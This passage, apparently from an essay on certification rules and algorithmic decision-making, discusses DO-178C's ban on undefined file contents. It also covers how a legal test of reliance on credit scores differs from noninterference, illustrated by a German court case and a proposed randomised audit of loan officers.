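The comment in the third version is harmless to customers, but DO-178C would not allow it, because the file may contain only elements that the requirements define. This strict rule is easier to enforce than a judgement about which contents matter. It also protects against a later version of the gate that starts to read the comment.

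The clerk's case shows the largest gap between law and noninterference. If the score changes the outcome for one applicant in a thousand, the model influences the process, but nobody would normally say the clerk draws strongly on the score. The legal test depends on how heavily the clerk usually relies on the score, whereas a single changed decision violates noninterference.

A high refusal rate can also overstate reliance. The officer who refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores may be following the score or reacting to missed payments that lowered the score and would have led to refusal anyway. The German court in OQ's case had more evidence than a refusal rate, because it found that the score normally determined whether and how a lender would deal with someone. A lender without such evidence could randomly assign good or poor scores to matched sets of past applications, give them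 to officers, and compare the refusals.
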